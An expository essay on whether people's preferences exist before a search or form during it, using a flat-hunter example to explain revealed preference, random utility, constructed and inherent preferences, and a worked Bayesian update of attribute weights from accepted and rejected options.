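# How people's preferences form while they explore options, and how such preferences are modelled

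## What it means to have a preference before, during and after a search

A person looking for a flat tells the letting agent that price matters most. She views a dozen places over six weeks, then chooses one because it is quiet, though it costs more than several she turned down. Afterwards, she may say that she had always cared about noise, or that she did not realise how much she cared until she stood in a bedroom above a bus stop. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and, lately, computer scientists have studied what happens to preferences during a search like hers. They disagree about whether her preference for the quiet flat existed before she started looking.

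Her case is invented, but real searches often follow this pattern. For *The Relevant Influence of Apparently Minor Housing Attributes in People's Housing Choice*, Molina, MacGregor and colleagues (2021) interviewed 42 people who had recently looked for a home in Wellington or Santiago. Early in the search, people focused mainly on price, size, location and type of dwelling. Once the remaining homes were roughly equal in these respects, they gave more weight to other attributes, such as orientation, damp, insulation and daylight. One searcher in Chile checked whether the kitchen extractor hoods actually led outside. The interviews were part of a wider study of comfort at home, so people presumably talked more about warmth and daylight than they would have in a neutral interview. The interviews are therefore better evidence that such attributes can decide a search than of how often they do.

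### The terms and the additive formula

A preference is a comparative attitude. A person prefers A to B if they rank A above B, whether or not they ever choose between them. Many economists still define preferences by choices instead, without reference to mental states, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. The usual reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), is that preferences are states of mind while choices are actions. People also seem to have preferences between things they cannot choose, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another. If preferences are states of mind, the flat-hunter could already have had one without having acted on it.

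An option is anything a person can accept or reject, such as a flat, a travel plan or a change to a design. Options differ on attributes, such as price or quiet. A utility function gives each option a number, higher for options the person likes more. It can match the person's ranking of the options exactly only if that ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal. It is transitive if, whenever they rank A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, they also rank A at least as high as C. Someone who cannot say how two flats compare does not have such a function, or does not have one yet.

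Most applied work uses an additive form:

u(x) = w₁·x₁ + … + wₙ·xₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the option's scores on n attributes, and each weight w is how much one attribute counts. Suppose the flat-hunter scores flats from 0 to 1 on cheapness and on quiet. The flat above the bus stop gets 0.9 for cheapness and 0.2 for quiet. A more expensive flat at the back of a courtyard gets 0.5 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.7 on cheapness and 0.3 on quiet, the bus-stop flat scores 0.69 in total and the courtyard flat 0.59. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 0.48 and 0.68, so the courtyard flat scores higher.

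If the two weights add up to one, the ranking flips when the weight on cheapness falls below 0.6. A person who gives cheapness a weight of 0.55 can therefore truthfully say that price matters most and still prefer the courtyard flat, so her remark to the agent may be consistent with the lease she signed.

The formula depends on two assumptions that a flat-hunter's preferences can easily violate. The first is independence, which means that the value she places on extra quiet does not depend on the flat's other attributes. If she would pay for quiet only in a flat with room for a desk, adding up separate values for each attribute will misrepresent her preferences. The second is that strength on one attribute can always make up for weakness on another. Molina and colleagues object to this second assumption. A searcher who sets a maximum price on a listings website is using a filter, a rule that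 removes options before she sees them, so a flat above that price is excluded however quiet it is. People who say "price matters most" might mean that price has a large weight or that they use it as a filter first, and they rarely specify which.

She also has to decide when to stop. The acceptance level is the utility at which a person is as likely to accept an option as to reject it. Herbert Simon, who argued that people settle for good enough instead of seeking the best, called it an aspiration level. *Competing Notions of Search for Home* (Dunning, 2017) quotes a 1955 passage in which Simon suggested that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

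### Five explanations of the dearer flat

Suppose that her ranking really did seem to change between the first week and the sixth. At least five different things could have happened.

A person looking for a flat may change her preference because she has learned new facts about the flats. The cheap one looked fine online until she found out about the night buses. She gives each attribute the same weight as before, but the cheap flat now scores lower for quiet. Economists have relied heavily on this kind of explanation since 1977, when George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising as responses to changes in information, prices or incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether this covers every case, because formal models in which only beliefs change are quite restrictive.

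Alternatively, she may have made a mistake because she was tired, the agent was pushing her, and she misread the rent. The formula has not changed, but her choice did not match her ranking, and on another day she would probably have chosen differently.

She may instead have learned about her own taste. In that case, she always put a high weight on quiet but did not know it, because she had never lived anywhere loud. Only her estimate of the weight has changed.

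A change of taste differs from learning because the weight itself changes. Perhaps she took a job with early shifts during the search and came to loathe noise. The difference would show if she had moved into the bus-stop flat in week one. She would have been miserable from the start if she already loathed noise without knowing it, but happy for a while if her taste changed later.

Last, she may have gained a new standard. She began to judge flats by quiet only after the courtyard. In the formula, n grows by one. A modeller can always represent this as a change of weight, by listing quiet from the beginning with a weight of zero, but that treats her as someone who could have reported not caring about quiet, when she would have had nothing to report.

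It is hard to tell whether someone has formed a new standard or just become aware of an old one. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for software agents that work with users, includes what it calls triggered preferences. Its example is a runner who does not know that shoes with carbon-fibre plates exist, hears of them from the agent, and realises that she wants them. Asking her beforehand would not have revealed this preference. Yet one could equally say that she always wanted to run faster and has just learned a fact about shoes.

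Two studies show that people often cannot state a preference until they have something to react to, but neither shows whether they lacked the preference beforehand or had it and could not yet state it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, one at a time. Participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) covers software that puts marks on the screen for users to react to. Participants rated 169 preferences and attributed 63% of them to "seeing the mark" rather than to something already on their minds. Such reports are weak evidence of whether a person already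 had the preference.

### Four views, and a search run twice

On the fixed view, preferences exist before the search and choices reveal them, with some error. The flat-hunter's weights did not change, and she chose the dearer flat because she learned new facts or made a mistake. On the discovery view, preferences already exist, but people learn them by trying options. Her opening remark about price was then an inaccurate guess about herself. On the construction view, people work out a preference when a choice or judgement calls for one, and the result depends on how the question is put. She thinks about money when asked for a budget and about sleep when standing in a silent bedroom, and neither answer is the true one. On the emergence view, the standards of success themselves take shape as the person works with candidate solutions. Seeing flats gives her ideas of what a flat could be good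 for, and those ideas then guide what she looks at next.

In the logic of preference, a person's ranking of options can have three kinds of gap, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She can fill some in exactly one way, by learning more or thinking harder. She could fill others in several ways, with nothing to settle which, and some cannot be filled at all. The view that preferences are discovered requires gaps of the first kind, while the views that they are constructed or emerge require at least some of the second. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought the weights of reasons were open in this second way. He wrote that "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights", and on his account deciding is partly a matter of assigning them.

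Now suppose that the flat-hunter could search twice, with no memory of the first time, and see the same flats in a different order.

On the strictest version of the fixed view, the order in which a buyer sees dwellings makes no difference. Dunning describes a 1996 model by Tu and Goldfinch in which the buyer gathers full information about the market and then takes the best dwelling. Real searchers stop early, though, so order can affect what they choose. With the earlier weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and an acceptance level of 0.55, both flats are acceptable, so she will probably take whichever she sees first, which could be the more expensive one. A run of good flats early on might also raise her acceptance level. The fixed view therefore allows two searches to end in different leases but, error and new facts aside, not in different rankings of the whole set of flats.

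The discovery view predicts rankings that differ during the search but converge as she gains experience. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) formalise this in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*. In their model, a consumer's true weights never change, but she does not know them. Each experience gives her a noisy reading of its utility, and she estimates the weights from all the readings so far by least squares, the ordinary method of fitting a line to data. The estimate depends on which experiences she has had, not their order, so two complete searches through the same flats, with the same readings, produce the same estimate.

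The mix of flats she sees matters much more. If nearly every quiet flat is also on the top floor, she can hardly tell whether she likes the silence or the view, and her estimates of how much she values each may keep changing. Della Lena and colleagues point out that such changes resemble what psychologists take as signs that people construct their preferences as they search. Changing estimates are therefore not enough to refute the view that she is discovering preferences she already had.

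On the construction view, the two rankings may also differ at the end, and more viewings won't necessarily make them agree. Her preference depends on the comparison in front of her when she decides, much as people sometimes choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2010), in *Values and preferences*, separate two meanings of "constructed": that a preference changes with context, and that a person calculates it at the time of choice. They hold that the first is always true and that the second is a matter of degree. Only the first predicts an order effect, because someone who calculates from the same inputs by the same method gets the same answer each time.

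Emergence predicts the largest difference between searches that begin with different flats. If she sees the courtyard flat first, she may judge later flats by how quiet they are. If she first sees a flat over a bakery where the neighbours all know each other, she may never consider quiet. The two searches could end with different lists of attributes, not just different weights on the same list. They could also diverge further if each new standard affects which flats she visits.

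### What turns on it for those who predict, advise or assist

A person's choices are easier to predict if the weights she gives to each attribute are fixed. Each flat she accepts or rejects is then evidence about those weights, and a modeller can keep updating an estimate of them. If she constructs her preferences instead, the modeller also needs to know how each choice was presented to her, and a forecast from one setting may fail in another. Even with fixed weights, a forecast can be wrong if it ignores the stages of a search. Molina and colleagues make this criticism of hedonic regression, the standard way of estimating what each attribute adds to the value of a home. They object that the method assumes buyers weigh location against the quality of the kitchen, when a buyer who searches in stages may never compare the two.

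Advisers face a different problem, because people may not have an answer to a direct question about their preferences. Environmental economists often ask people what they would pay for cleaner air or a protected river. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Gregory (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that such surveys make unrealistic mental demands on respondents, and called for a constructive approach instead. If people have no figure in mind until they are asked, the adviser's job is closer to helping them work one out than to recording it. This gives the adviser more influence over the result and more responsibility for it.

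A shopping assistant has to decide whether to ask a question, show an example or explain a feature. Saracay and colleagues built simulated shoppers who can answer questions about some features right away, but need examples for others and an explanation for the rest. They then tested shopping agents based on five language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences in advance. When it had to work them out over five turns of conversation, agent and shopper together found the right item 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, but questions alone were not enough.

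The size of that drop is partly due to the design, since the simulated shoppers cannot judge an item on features they have not yet learned about. Although the paper describes preferences as constructed, each shopper has a target item from the start, which fixes what they will turn out to want on every feature. In the terms used here, that is discovery, because the agent can uncover the target but cannot change it.

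Researchers fix the target because it is otherwise hard to say what counts as success. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), a study of agents that revise a user's request when it rules out good plans, also gives its simulated user a fixed utility, so every revision can be scored exactly. The paper acknowledges that real users may form or change their preferences as they see options, and that its set-up cannot show how to measure an agent's help when they do. The flat-hunter's agent faces the same problem. An agent who followed her first-week instructions exactly, filtering out everything above the cheapest third of the market, would never have shown her the courtyard.

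## The case that preferences exist before the search

The flat-hunter told the agent that price mattered most, then signed a lease on one of the more expensive flats. On the fixed view, the lease is better evidence of the flat-hunter's preferences, because what people do with their own money reveals more than what they say. If people's choices are consistent, one ranking can explain them all, and there is no need to suppose that the ranking changed during the search.

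### Choices that fit a single ranking

In 1938, while a doctoral student at Harvard, Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, an approach now known as revealed preference. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. His 1938 paper complained that even very modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and many later readers took him for a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that they were mistaken. From about mid-1938, Samuelson was defending ordinal utility, in which numbers are used only to rank the options.

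If a person takes A when she could have had B, she reveals a preference for A over B. The test is whether all the preferences she reveals fit one ranking. Suppose three people each choose from different combinations of the bus-stop flat, the courtyard flat and a flat over a bakery.

| Flats on offer | Ana takes | Ben takes | Carla takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus stop, courtyard | Bus stop | Bus stop | Bus stop |
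| Courtyard, bakery | Courtyard | Courtyard | Courtyard |
| Bus stop, bakery | Bus stop | Bus stop | Bakery |
| All three | Bus stop | Courtyard | (not offered) |

Ana passes because her choices fit a ranking with the bus stop flat first, the courtyard flat second and the bakery flat third. Any three numbers in descending order can serve as her utilities, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 0.69, 0.59 and 0.49. We can therefore infer her ranking from her choices, but little about how much she weighs price against quiet.

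Ben's choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that, leaving ties aside, someone who chooses A when B is available must never choose B when A is available. He took the bus-stop flat over the courtyard flat when there were two on offer, but the courtyard flat over the bus-stop flat when there were three. No utility function can rank each above the other. If an observer has seen a choice from every combination of options, satisfying the weak axiom is enough to guarantee that a utility function exists.

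Carla never directly reverses a choice, but her choices form a circle. Da Silva and Bonini point out in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* that avoiding direct reversals does not guarantee a single ranking. If someone had offered her all three flats, any choice would have contradicted an earlier one. Researchers seldom observe every combination, so, as Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022) explain in *Supplement to Preferences*, they have to rely on the strong axiom, which also rules out circles.

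Real shoppers usually break these rules somewhere, so economists also measure by how much. The most common measure, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), is the Afriat Efficiency Index. Say a shopper spends €100 on one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost €97. Later, at other prices, she spends €100 on the second basket when the first would have cost €96. Her choices rank each basket above the other. The contradiction disappears if we ignore the smaller of the two possible savings, 3%, so she scores 0.97, where 1 means perfectly consistent.

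The fixed view predicts a high score, but someone who constructs her preferences the same way each time would also get one. The test also needs repeated choices, so it can be applied to a shopper with a year of receipts but not to the flat-hunter, who signed only one lease.

### Stable utility with random error

Ben and Carla may still have fixed preferences. In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone studied people's preferences among foods using a model in which their judgements vary at random around a stable value. The economist Daniel McFadden later developed this idea, random utility, into a standard tool for forecasting choices. Each option's utility has a stable part and a random part:

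U(x) = u(x) + ε

In the most widely used version, the logit model, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(u(A) − u(B))))

where s measures how closely her choices follow the stable part. At s = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as s grows she almost always takes the better option. (If her acceptance level replaces u(B), the same curve gives the chance that she accepts a flat seen on its own.)

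If the stable utilities are 0.69 for the bus-stop flat and 0.59 for the courtyard flat, and s is 10, she picks the bus-stop flat 73% of the time. If she made the choice twice, with fresh errors, her two answers would differ in about 39% of cases, even though her taste had not changed. If the bakery flat has a utility of 0.49, a person with these utilities who chooses once from each pair will also produce a circle like Carla's about one time in eight.

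The random part can stand for a lapse or a passing mood. It can also stand for something the person knows and the modeller does not, such as that her mother lives round the corner from the courtyard. In that case she has made no error and would choose the same flat every time.

Some evidence suggests that inconsistency of the first kind depends on how people decide. In *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009) ran five experiments in which people chose between pairs of products under conditions that led them to rely more or less on their emotional reactions. People who relied more on their emotions chose more consistently, which Lee, Amir and Ariely attribute to less "cognitive noise". This could happen if people already had stable preferences and deliberation added noise to them. It could also happen if people made up their preferences on the spot and gut reactions were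 a steadier way of doing so.

Successful forecasts of demand for new options are harder to explain without preexisting preferences. McFadden used data on the journeys people already made to predict demand for Bay Area Rapid Transit, the San Francisco rail system, before it existed. He could do this only because the importance people gave to attributes such as time and cost carried over to a train none of them had ridden. However, the forecast was about travellers as a group, and individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions without making it less accurate.

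### Changed prices and skills instead of changed tastes

Random error cannot explain lasting changes. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) tried to explain even this without assuming that tastes change. They wrote that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

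Stigler and Becker's argument depends on people having preferences over what they call commodities, which people produce by combining purchased goods with time and skill, rather than over the goods themselves. One such commodity is music appreciation. How much of it a person gets from an evening's listening depends on her skill as a listener, which grows with past listening. After years of listening, an hour of Bach therefore yields more appreciation at forty than it did at twenty. Because each unit of appreciation takes her less time, she consumes more of it, just as people generally buy more of a good when its price falls. Her utility function stays the same throughout, even though it looks to her friends as if she has acquired a taste for Bach.

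In harmful addiction, by contrast, past heroin use lowers a user's capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria barely responds to its price, heroin use rises while euphoria falls. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes the addiction, though most people would say the reverse.

They treat habit as a way of saving on search. Suppose that a shopper buys the same item again and again, that each search for a good price costs C, that the item costs about p, and that the price she found worsens by a fraction δ with each purchase. She does best to search again after about

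r = √(2C / (δ·p))

purchases. If a search costs half as much as the item and the price drifts up by 1% each time, she should look around once in every ten purchases. For the other nine she goes back to the same shop, and an observer could easily mistake this for loyalty. Advertising fits the scheme as well. An advert adds to what consumers know, or think they know, about a product, so they believe they get more of a commodity such as prestige for the same money. Its effective price falls and they buy more.

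The flat-hunter may have valued a good night's sleep as much on the first day as she ever would, but not yet learned to stand still in a bedroom and listen for noise. In that case, her ranking of particular flats could have changed a good deal over the weeks of viewings even though her preference for sleep stayed fixed.

Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They argue that anyone can explain any change in behaviour by a change of taste, but that this explanation goes no further. Prices and incomes are at least observable, and economic theory limits the effects they can have. A commentary from the Mises Institute objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition, relabelling them as changes in "consumption capital", their term for accumulated skill and experience.

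The objection applies wherever nobody measures skill separately, because unmeasured skill explains behaviour no better than unmeasured taste does. It applies even to their prediction that a tax will reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only slightly and that of beneficially addictive goods a lot. They also suggest telling the two kinds of goods apart by how strongly demand responds to price, and if a good has been classified that way, its response to a tax can't test the prediction. The account of habit is less vulnerable to the objection, since an economist can measure search costs and price drift without asking about tastes.

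### Preferences that lie dormant

By the 2000s the main challenge to the view that preferences are fixed came from psychologists, whose experiments showed that people's choices changed with the way a question was asked. In the best-known case, people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor at Stanford, had produced some of these findings himself, but in 2008 he argued that his field had concluded too much from them.

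Simonson's explanation was that people are bad at judging absolute values and trade-offs. Like almost everyone, the flat-hunter cannot say what ten decibels less traffic noise is worth in monthly rent, but she can easily tell which of two bedrooms is quieter. She therefore relies on whatever comparison is available, so an experimenter who chooses the comparison can change her answer even if she has a stable liking for quiet.

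Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) report in *The Synthesis of Preference* that he also criticised researchers for often engineering their tasks to produce the effects they were looking for, and for rarely checking whether the effects lasted. Findings on whether they last are still mixed. According to *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, one study found that a constructed preference persisted for years and another that it receded within minutes.

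Simonson proposed that people have inherent preferences, which "reside within a person over an extended period, even before being tested", rather than constructing them from nothing. He gave the example of a pillow that he liked at once, though he had been satisfied with how he slept. In his reply to critics, *Regarding inherent preferences*, he used the examples of liquorice and chilli peppers. He argued that how much someone will like either is largely settled before they first taste it, although context may mask the liking. Such a preference is dormant. The person could not report it, and it is not a conscious or unconscious attitude stored in memory. Simonson's position is close to the discovery view, but he mainly defends the claim that the preference exists before the tasting.

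Kivetz and colleagues were sympathetic to the idea that preferences exist before the search, but they spoke instead of dispositions towards broad qualities, such as comfort or speed, which turn into preferences for particular products only when a person meets them. They suggested that nobody had an inherent preference for the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive remote, but that many people may have had a disposition towards lifelike games. They also pointed out that experiments on how preferences are constructed tend to rely on some stable preferences. For example, some experiments add a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. If the decoy is worse because it is noisier, it can make the other option look good only to someone who already prefers less noise.

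To combine the two sides, they took up a formula that Amos Tversky and Simonson had published in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S)

Here v is the stable part of an option's utility, g is the part that depends on S, the set of options on offer, and θ is the weight on g. Let v be 0.69 for the bus-stop flat and 0.59 for the courtyard flat. Suppose that adding a third flat, noisier and more expensive than the courtyard flat, gives the courtyard flat a g of 0.3 and the bus-stop flat a g of zero. The courtyard flat then has a higher utility than the bus-stop flat if θ is above one third. If θ is zero, the set of options has no effect on utility, as in the fixed view.

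James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, who had done much to develop the theory of construction, questioned Simonson's argument in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They replied that their theory had always allowed for stable preferences, that the meaning of "inherent" was unclear, and that it would be better to study the conditions under which preferences become stable. They added that construction can affect how much people enjoy a thing as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. This is a problem for Simonson because, if the setting also shapes enjoyment, a person's reaction to a first taste of liquorice is not reliable evidence of a preference that existed beforehand.

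Kivetz and colleagues conceded that it is currently difficult to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference drove a particular choice. Stable choices do not show that a preference is inherent, because a person may repeatedly construct the same preference in the same setting. In his rejoinder, Simonson allows that preferences may change while dormant, which makes testing even harder. A fair test would have to measure people's dispositions first, then use them to predict which unfamiliar things they will like. Kivetz and colleagues called for research of roughly this kind, including studies of children too young to talk.

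### An error term that fits too much

Any model that attributes inconsistent choices to random error risks being able to explain any behaviour. The logit model gives every possible series of choices some probability, so no single choice can refute it. If the modeller also lets the errors follow a different pattern for each set of options, they can reproduce any choice frequencies, even if each flat's utility stays fixed. A large estimated weight on quiet is also ambiguous on its own, because it may mean that a person cares a lot about quiet or that she chooses very consistently.

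Defenders answer by restricting the error. If its distribution stays the same whatever else is on offer, adding a flat to the list can never raise the chance that she picks one of the flats already there. This rule, called regularity, is testable, and Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that decoys violate it. The restricted model's prediction is therefore wrong for some sets of options. A defender can then add a context term such as θ·g and keep v fixed, though this concedes part of the critics' case. Like the error, this term needs to be estimated on some choices and tested on others.

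### Choices made without looking closely

A choice may also be weak evidence of preference because the person never looked properly at what she turned down. If the bus-stop flat was on page four of the listings and she stopped at page two, taking the courtyard flat reveals nothing about how she ranks the two. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) warns that naive uses of revealed preference can go wrong in this way, but also cites work showing that economists can recover preferences if they model attention correctly, or if prices vary enough under certain assumptions. The recovery is partial. In simulations of choosers with imperfect attention and five options, *Revealed Attentional Interference* found that an analyst could establish an average of between five and seven of the ten pairwise preferences.

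The choosers in *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) had a fixed preference from the start, so the result shows how much of that preference an analyst can recover, but not whether real people have a fixed preference before they search.

Even someone who sees every option may find it too much effort to work out what each is worth to her. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) shows that this can badly mislead a researcher who uses the standard method of eliciting what people would pay. In this method, each participant names a value, the researcher draws a price at random, and anyone who named more than the price buys at that price. People who know what the product is worth to them do best to answer truthfully.

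In their example, a product is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half, so the true average is 1/2. Nobody knows their own value, and nobody finds out for certain because that costs more than 1. Everyone does get a free hint, which reads "0" or "1". Half the time, the hints are accurate for everyone. The other half, everyone gets a "1" regardless of their value, and participants cannot tell which situation they are in. Someone who gets a "0" knows the product is worthless to her. Someone who gets a "1" works out that her value is 1 with probability 2/3, and truthfully reports 2/3. When the hints are uninformative, everyone reports 2/3, so that is the average. When they are accurate, half the people report 2/3 and half report 0, for an average of 1/3. The researcher is wrong either way, and would have done better to guess 1/2 without asking anyone. A larger sample does not help,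 because the hints are accurate or uninformative for everyone at once, so the errors do not average out.

As a remedy, Camara and colleagues propose asking participants to predict the average answer before naming their own values, and paying them generously for accuracy. This gives participants a reason to investigate until their remaining errors are unrelated and cancel out. The average answer then matches the true average in favourable equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour), and is at least as good as the best guess without a survey in unfavourable ones. For some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price, no method can guarantee even that. The guarantees assume very large samples and no limit on payments.

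This partly rescues the fixed view, but critics of that view would dispute the assumption Camara and colleagues make, that each person can learn her own value for an option at some finite cost. On this assumption, the flat-hunter could learn what the courtyard flat had been worth to her all along by spending enough nights there.

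## Updating a distribution over weights from accepted and rejected options

The flat-hunter cannot tell the agent how much a quiet bedroom is worth to her, and even if her weights are fixed, the one flat she rents reveals little about them. Each yes or no she gives to a flat the agent shows her provides some evidence. A modeller, who might be the agent or the software behind a listings site, can start with several guesses at her weights, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities after every answer.

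In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed an early version they called adaptive utility, in which the person herself does the learning. She expects to enjoy something a certain amount, finds out how much she actually enjoys it, and uses the difference to revise her beliefs about her own utility function.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that learns a patient's utilities by asking questions, then recommends whether to have prenatal testing. The tests could detect Down's syndrome but raised the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depended on how a woman felt about each outcome. The usual advice was to test every woman over 35, whatever her preferences. The program instead treated a new patient's utilities as a random draw from a population distribution, estimated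 from the utilities of 51 pregnant women in an earlier study, and narrowed that distribution with each answer. Although the model had 108 outcomes, in tests on women left out of the estimate the program needed only about two to nine questions on average to reach a recommendation that was, by its own estimate, close to the best.

Later work often keeps the same parts. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), for example, combines an additive utility function, a prior over its weights, and a response model that gives the probability of each answer given the weights.

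### The chance that she accepts a flat

Let "accept" mean that she puts a flat on her shortlist, so that she can accept more than one. The usual response model is the logit curve again, with her acceptance level τ in place of a second flat:

P(accept | w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(u − τ)))

Here u is the flat's utility if her weights are w, and β measures how steadily she chooses, as s did for choices between two flats. The probability that she rejects the flat is one minus the probability that she accepts it.

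If β is 1, she accepts a flat one point above her acceptance level 73% of the time, a flat two points above it 88% of the time, and a flat three points above it 95% of the time. As β grows, she gets closer to accepting every flat above that level and rejecting every flat below it.

The curve assumes that people make more mistakes when an option is close to the borderline. This is plausible, and Chajewska and colleagues report that their patients' answers were least reliable near the point of indifference. The curve is less suitable for slips unrelated to the flat, such as pressing the wrong button. A modeller who expects such slips can add a small fixed chance of a random answer. If one answer in ten is random, no single answer can multiply the odds between two sets of weights by more than 19.

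After each answer, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each candidate w:

posterior(w) = prior(w) × likelihood(w) / total

The likelihood of a candidate weight w is the probability that the person would give the answer she gave if w were her true weight. The posterior probability of w is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the candidates so that the posterior probabilities add up to one.

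### Two flats, step by step

Suppose that flats differ only in how quiet and how central they are, each scored from 0 to 10, and that the two weights add up to one:

u = w·quiet + (1 − w)·central

The modeller thinks w, her weight on quiet, is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and gives each value a prior of 1/3. Let β be 1 and τ be 6.

Flat A scores 9 for quiet and 3 for central. She rejects it.

| w | Utility of A | u − τ | P(reject) | Prior × P(reject) | Posterior |
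|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2·9 + 0.8·3 = 4.2 | −1.8 | 0.858 | 0.286 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 | 0.5·9 + 0.5·3 = 6.0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.8·9 + 0.2·3 = 7.8 | 1.8 | 0.142 | 0.047 | 0.095 |

The fifth column adds up to 0.5, so each posterior is twice the figure to its left. Someone with a weight of 0.8 on quiet would probably have liked flat A, so the rejection makes that value much less likely. At a weight of 0.5, the flat is exactly on the borderline and the chance of rejection equals the average across the three candidates, so the probability stays at 1/3.

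Flat B scores 4 for quiet and 9 for central. She accepts it. The posterior from flat A now serves as the prior.

| w | Utility of B | u − τ | P(accept) | Prior × P(accept) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2·4 + 0.8·9 = 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.572 × 0.881 = 0.504 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.5·4 + 0.5·9 = 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.333 × 0.622 = 0.207 | 0.282 |
| 0.8 | 0.8·4 + 0.2·9 = 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.095 × 0.269 = 0.025 | 0.034 |

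The total this time is 0.737, and the last column is rounded so that it adds up to one. The modeller's average estimate of w is

0.2·0.684 + 0.5·0.282 + 0.8·0.034 ≈ 0.31

The estimated weight started at 0.5 and was 0.36 after the first flat. The rejection moved the estimate further than the acceptance did because it separated the candidate weights better. The rejection multiplied the odds of 0.2 against 0.8 by about 6, and the acceptance multiplied them by 3.3.

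A different prior would have given a different result. If she had told the agent that quiet mattered above all else, the modeller might have put 80% on w = 0.8 and 10% on each of the other candidates. Her two answers would still have cut that 80% to 22%. But a candidate with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever she does. Her answers also cannot add an attribute, such as daylight, that the modeller left out of the formula.

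Showing her flat B first would have led to the same posterior, because the likelihoods are multiplied and their order doesn't matter. This requires her answer to each flat to depend only on her weights and that flat. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption for a system that learns what a user likes through conversation. The assumption lets the system update after each turn without going back over earlier ones. It fails if seeing flat A changes how she judges flat B, as it may on the construction and emergence views.

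The posterior describes what the modeller knows, so a narrow one does not show that her preferences are settled. Even if she made up a new weight at each viewing, the posterior would narrow as her answers accumulated, typically around whichever single weight fitted them least badly.

### What a rejection can and cannot tell

A person accepts or rejects a flat as a whole, so the modeller has to decide which features led to a rejection. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) face the same difficulty in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where software learns from a person's verdicts on long sequences of actions. They call it the credit assignment problem.

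People may reject an option for a reason the model leaves out. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, describe a police district plan that balances the workload perfectly but that officials reject because it splits an established neighbourhood. They model a plan's desirability as the sum of a part the planner can predict from measured features and a remainder. If a smell of damp lowered flat A's utility by three points, the chance of a rejection would be 99%, 95% or 77% for the three values of w. The posterior would then be 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28, hardly different from the prior. A modeller who does not know about the damp arrives at 0.572, 0.333 and 0.095 and concludes that the person choosing does not care much about quiet. People also reject some options because those options are hard to judge, which is unrelated to w.

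Even with every attribute listed, a rejection could mean that she cares little about quiet, that she is hard to please, or that she answers carelessly. The example does not show this ambiguity because it treats τ and β as known.

Suppose that τ might be 6 or 8, with equal probability. The modeller then updates six candidates together, one for each pair of w and τ. After the person rejects flat A, the probability that τ is 8 rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and the probability that w is 0.2 rises only to 0.47 instead of 0.572, because high standards could also explain the rejection. When she accepts flat B, the probability that τ is 8 falls to 0.38, because a fussy person would probably have refused it, and the probability that w is 0.2 rises to 0.70. A mixture of acceptances and rejections therefore helps to separate weights from standards in a way that rejections alone cannot.

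A flat that scores 7 for both quiet and central has a utility of 7 whatever w is, so her answer to it gives information about her acceptance level and steadiness but not about her weights.

*Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) uses joint updating of this kind for a related problem, in which both the user's target and the notion of relevance behind the feedback are unknown. It keeps a probability for each combination of the two and sums over one to get a distribution for the other. It models pass-or-fail feedback with a logistic curve whose steepness and offset correspond to β and τ.

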